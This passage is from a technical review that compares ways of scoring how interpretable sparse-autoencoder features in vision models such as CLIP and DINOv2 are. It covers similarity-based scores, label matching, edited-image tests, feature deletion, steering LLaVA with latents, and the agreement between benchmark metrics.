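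On bird photos, DINOv2's raw features had a higher MS than the SAE latents in all four layers tested, but a lower AIS. The formula can explain the MS result here too. Raw features are dense, and their average MS was between 0.060 and 0.061 in every layer. Similarly, the raw CLIP neurons in the study by Pach and colleagues all scored close to the judge's baseline. The AIS result is most convincing for the final layer, where the latents averaged 0.35 and the raw features 0.28. In each of the three earlier layers, between 127 and 181 raw features had no usable score.

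A defender of MS could reply that AIS also depends on other neural networks. The language model receives only the details that the captioner includes, and LLaVA encodes images with CLIP, so AIS may miss some of what CLIP misses. Scores vary with the language model too. On one SAE, AIS averaged 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model, 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter one and 0.33 with a larger one. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the captions lose visual information, that the grid omits the layout of the scene, and that most of the descriptions use rather generic words. They say it is therefore unclear how far a low AIS reflects the latents themselves.

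This reply gives more reason to doubt a low AIS than a high one. A latent can get a low AIS because a caption left something out, but it is hard to get a high one unless the description predicts at least part of the latent's behaviour. The matching pursuit latents had the highest average AIS and the lowest average MS, and for them I would trust AIS more, given the formula.

The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the latents with higher MS within one SAE also have higher AIS. Someone using MS to pick latents would need to know this. A much better test, which would need no new captions, would be to recompute MS with the published formula and one judge for all three networks, then correlate it with AIS latent by latent.

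### Matching features to labels

Another approach starts from concepts that people have already labelled. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses the 312 bird attributes in CUB, such as a striped breast, and the 80 object categories in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. It treats a latent as either on or off for each image and compares this with whether the image has the label.

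The comparison uses F1, which combines precision (of the images that activate the latent, the share with the label) and recall (of the images with the label, the share that activate the latent). If 100 images have the label and the latent activates on 60 of them and on no other images, precision is 1, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.75.

An SAE may split one concept across several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also match each label to a small group of latents. Their method picks the latent that fits the label best, removes the images it covers, and looks for another that fits the rest. It stops when F1 no longer improves or the group reaches its maximum size, usually three. In the example, a second latent might fire on 30 of the remaining 40 images and on 10 images without the label. The pair would then cover 90 of the 100 labelled images, and F1 would rise to 0.90. The average F1 over all labels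 is the SAE's MATCHScore.

Label-based scores are fairer to broad concepts than coherence scores are. A latent that fires for every dog and nothing else matches the label "dog" perfectly, even if a judge rates a chihuahua and a greyhound as rather different. But a clean latent for something nobody labelled gets no credit. With at most three latents per label, the 80 COCO labels can involve at most 240 of an SAE's 4,096 latents, so most latents don't contribute to the score.

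A latent can also match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the labelled object. In one SAE, the four top images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" all related to tennis, and one contained no visible ball. This latent would probably get a high coherence score, which would be correct if we call it a tennis latent. But someone who mistook it for a ball detector could not discover the error from either the coherence score or the match with the label.

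### Testing features on edited images

To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one labelled property. They used the image generator FLUX.2 to change an attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, or to remove an object from a scene. Filtering left 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scene images.

TAPAScore measures whether the matched latents respond to an edit. When an edit changes a bird's breast from solid to spotted, the score rises by 1 if a latent for spotted breasts switches on and by another 1 if a latent for solid breasts switches off. A response in the wrong direction lowers the score. The final score is the average over all pairs. Its maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

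Blind rechecks suggest that about 10% of the bird photo pairs that passed the automatic filter without manual review are faulty. Matched groups for attributes that the edit should have left unchanged changed state about 21% of the time for birds and 12% for scenes. Some of these changes may come from small unintended edits by the generator, and some may come from latents that respond to more than their label.

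Klotz and colleagues then checked MS directly by comparing SAEs trained on CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. MATCHScore fell clearly for both controls and TAPAScore fell almost to zero, but average MS changed little.

This result is more worrying for MS than the missing correlation with AIS, because a measure of interpretability should distinguish a trained SAE from random numbers. Klotz and colleagues note that MS wasn't designed to score whole SAEs, but Pach and colleagues propose averaging it over a layer to assess the layer's overall quality, and papers often use it that way.

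The datasets may explain part of the failure. With random activations, MS is roughly the average similarity of the whole dataset. This average is probably high in CUB, where every image shows a bird, so a trained SAE has less room to do better. In COCO, a latent for umbrellas may fire on beaches, streets and cafés, and a judge that embeds whole images will rate those scenes as quite different. On ImageNet, where most photos centre on one object, the SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained had an average MS well above the judge's baseline. Average MS may therefore work reasonably well on ImageNet and poorly on crowded scenes. The best latents in a trained SAE might still stand out even when the average doesn't.

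The label-based measures also disagree with each other in places. For TopK SAEs on CUB, MATCHScore kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. Across all SAEs trained on CLIP, the two measures were positively correlated for birds. For scenes, the correlation was near zero when groups of latents could match a label, and negative when only single latents could. Larger SAEs seem to contain more latents that fit a label by coincidence or association but don't respond when the labelled thing changes.

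Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized SAEs. On CUB, two of the four kinds of SAE had their best MATCHScores with 256 or 512 latents, fewer than the number of dimensions in the CLIP embeddings. The SAEs with the highest individual MS scores in the study by Pach and colleagues were far wider, with expansion factors of up to 64. But CUB has only about 6,000 training images, and for two of the designs, reconstruction on new images got worse as the SAE grew. That suggests overfitting, so the advice may not apply to SAEs trained on a million photos.

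### Comparing images by their active latents

The Tversky score of Filus and Pokuciński needs no second network or human labels. It is based on the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of similarity, which describes objects as sets of features. Tversky's formula can weight shared and unshared features differently, but Filus and Pokuciński weight them equally, so the similarity of two images is the share of latents active in either image that are active in both.

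They expect a latent with one meaning to fire in similar contexts. A latent for birds' wings, for instance, should often fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers. This is plausible for parts of objects but much less so for properties that turn up everywhere, as a small example shows:

| Images that activate the latent | Other active latents | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engine and tomato, for a "red" latent | vehicle, road, ladder / fruit, leaf, kitchen | 1/7 = 0.14 |
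| Seagull and lighthouse, for a latent with two meanings | sea, sky, rocks, wings / sea, sky, rocks, tower | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The "red" latent has one clear meaning but gets the lower score. The other latent responds to seagulls and lighthouses separately, and it scores well because both tend to appear by the sea. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking how much the embeddings of a latent's images vary, to guard against latents that fire together for no good reason. This check again relies on an encoder, and it wouldn't help here if the encoder also treats coastal photos as alike.

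The Tversky score agrees closely with MS for most SAEs on DINOv3. For CLIP, the correlation across latents rises with K, averaging 0.40 for K = 10, 0.67 for K = 32 and 0.86 for K = 64.

Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to the anisotropy of its embeddings, which affects MS. But anisotropy alone can't explain why the agreement is so good at K = 64, because the CLIP embeddings don't change with K. The SAEs may be part of the reason. A simple classifier could identify an image's class from the CLIP latents 84% to 88% of the time with K = 32 or 64, but only 56% to 72% with K = 10. When the active latents carry less information about what an image shows, counting shared latents is a poorer way to compare images.

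### Deleting features

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether SAEs with higher scores have latents that matter more for classification. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet from the latents. For each class, they set the latents with the largest classifier weights to zero and measured how much accuracy on that class fell.

They then took 18 SAEs for each network and correlated the drop with each SAE's average score. Each network was its own judge for MS.

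| Latents removed | DINOv3, MS | DINOv3, Tversky | CLIP, MS | CLIP, Tversky | BLIP2, MS | BLIP2, Tversky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

These are some of the strongest correlations between a coherence score and anything other than similarity. The latents to remove are chosen using the classifier's weights, so neither score influences the choice. Filus and Pokuciński conclude that the Tversky score is the better guide for CLIP. The advantage is small when only one latent is removed. With 18 SAEs, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.89.

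Sparsity could produce much of the correlation by itself. If an SAE describes each image with 10 latents, removing one takes away a larger part of the description than it would with 64. SAEs with a small K also tend to have higher Tversky scores, and Pach and colleagues found higher MS with a small K. The scores and the drop in accuracy would then rise together even if coherence had no effect on the drop. Comparing SAEs with the same K would help, although that leaves only six for each network.

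The starting accuracy also matters, because a classifier that gets a class right 56% of the time can lose at most 56 percentage points, while one that starts at 88% can lose 88. This may be why the correlations for CLIP disappear when 32 latents are removed, since CLIP's K = 10 SAEs have high Tversky scores but the least accuracy to lose. Filus and Pokuciński also suspect that the weak classifiers are the cause.

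Another gap is that the test measures damage only to the target class. It therefore can't distinguish a latent that affects only spaniels from an "any animal" latent that causes a large drop for spaniels and 30 other classes. The spaniel-only latent would be better evidence of a single meaning.

### Steering with features

A complementary test is to boost a feature, which should add its concept to the output without changing anything else. Pach and colleagues placed an SAE between the CLIP encoder and the language model in LLaVA, then fixed one latent's activation at a chosen value. They gave the model a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the activation of a latent for pencils, the poem gradually became one about pencils.

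In a larger test, they boosted each of 100 latents while LLaVA answered ten unrelated requests, such as inventing a holiday. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the concept appeared and whether the answer still followed the request. They also tried suppressing concepts in descriptions of images. They compared steering with latents to difference in means, which steers with a direction calculated from average activations.

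| Result | SAE latents | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Concept inserted | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Concept inserted and request followed | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Concept suppressed | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Concept suppressed and unrelated content kept | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The latents are about as effective as the older method and considerably more precise. Still, more than half of the insertions failed at least one criterion.

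In a simpler check, LLaVA had to name the content of an image in one word. Steering raised the CLIP similarity between that word and the latent's top images from 0.21 to 0.26. Correct pairs of images and class names average 0.28, and random pairs 0.19. The effect is sizeable, but CLIP similarity is hardly an independent measure here, since the latents came from a CLIP encoder.

Pach and colleagues describe MS as a strong tool for choosing latents that will steer precisely. Their results don't test this, because they don't compare the steering success of high-scoring and low-scoring latents. They also report that latents with high MS don't always have precise effects; for example, steering with a latent for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog.

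That is not necessarily due to MS alone. Pach and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does, in which case even a perfectly specific latent could have a vague effect. They add that some latents detect a concept without having any clear steering effect. A latent's activating images show what it responds to, but the effect of changing it depends on the rest of the network. A useful next step would be to plot steering success against MS for the 100 latents they have already tested.

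### How well benchmarks agree with one another

Poor agreement between two measures can also mean that one or both are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined this for language models, using the metrics in SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs. It left out the noisiest metrics and compared how the others rank the same SAEs.

One set contained four deliberately different SAEs, with two designs and two levels of sparsity, and the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. The other set was the four Matryoshka variants mentioned earlier. Its average was 0.08, so one metric's ranking of the variants barely predicted another's. Even two settings of the same test, which predicts a concept from either one latent or ten, had a rank correlation of −0.4. Each correlation is very rough because it is based on only four SAEs, but the averages cover many pairs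 of metrics.

Noise can produce low agreement even when two metrics measure the same thing. Suppose two metrics would agree perfectly without noise, but only 20% of the variance in each comes from real differences between SAEs. If their errors are independent, the two metrics will correlate at 0.2. Noise affects coherence scores in the same way, so if the average MS of two similar SAEs differs by 0.01, a second metric may well rank them in the opposite order.

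The formula and the changing judges explain the disagreement in Chiaburu and colleagues' comparison better than noise does. The SAEs in that comparison ranged from 0.8% to 50% of latents active, and metrics usually agree on differences that large.

The audit also found that some tests based on deleting latents measure the wrong thing. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) closely resembles the deletion test of Filus and Pokuciński. It trains classifiers for related classes, removes the latents that matter most to one classifier, and subtracts the damage to the others from the damage to that one. When TPP removed 500 latents, scores fell as the SAEs were trained for longer, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse.

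On artificial data with known true features, TPP scores with ten latents removed had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. On another deletion-based metric, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A large effect from deleting latents therefore isn't enough to show that an SAE has found the right features, even when the test subtracts the damage to other classes.

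Description-based scores may not distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. The audit cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs with random features did as well as trained ones on automated interpretation of language models. The shuffled-caption test by Chiaburu and colleagues doesn't rule this out for images, because it changed the captions but not the SAE. Scoring an untrained SAE with the same captions would test for it.

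Coherence scores haven't been tested against known features with a method like the audit's. Klotz and colleagues describe a benchmark that could be used for such a test, in which each image is a collage of separate objects and a good SAE should have a latent for each object. Its scenes are simple, but a researcher could build a perfect latent for each object, mix some of them to make latents with two meanings, and check whether each judge scores the perfect latents higher than the mixed ones.
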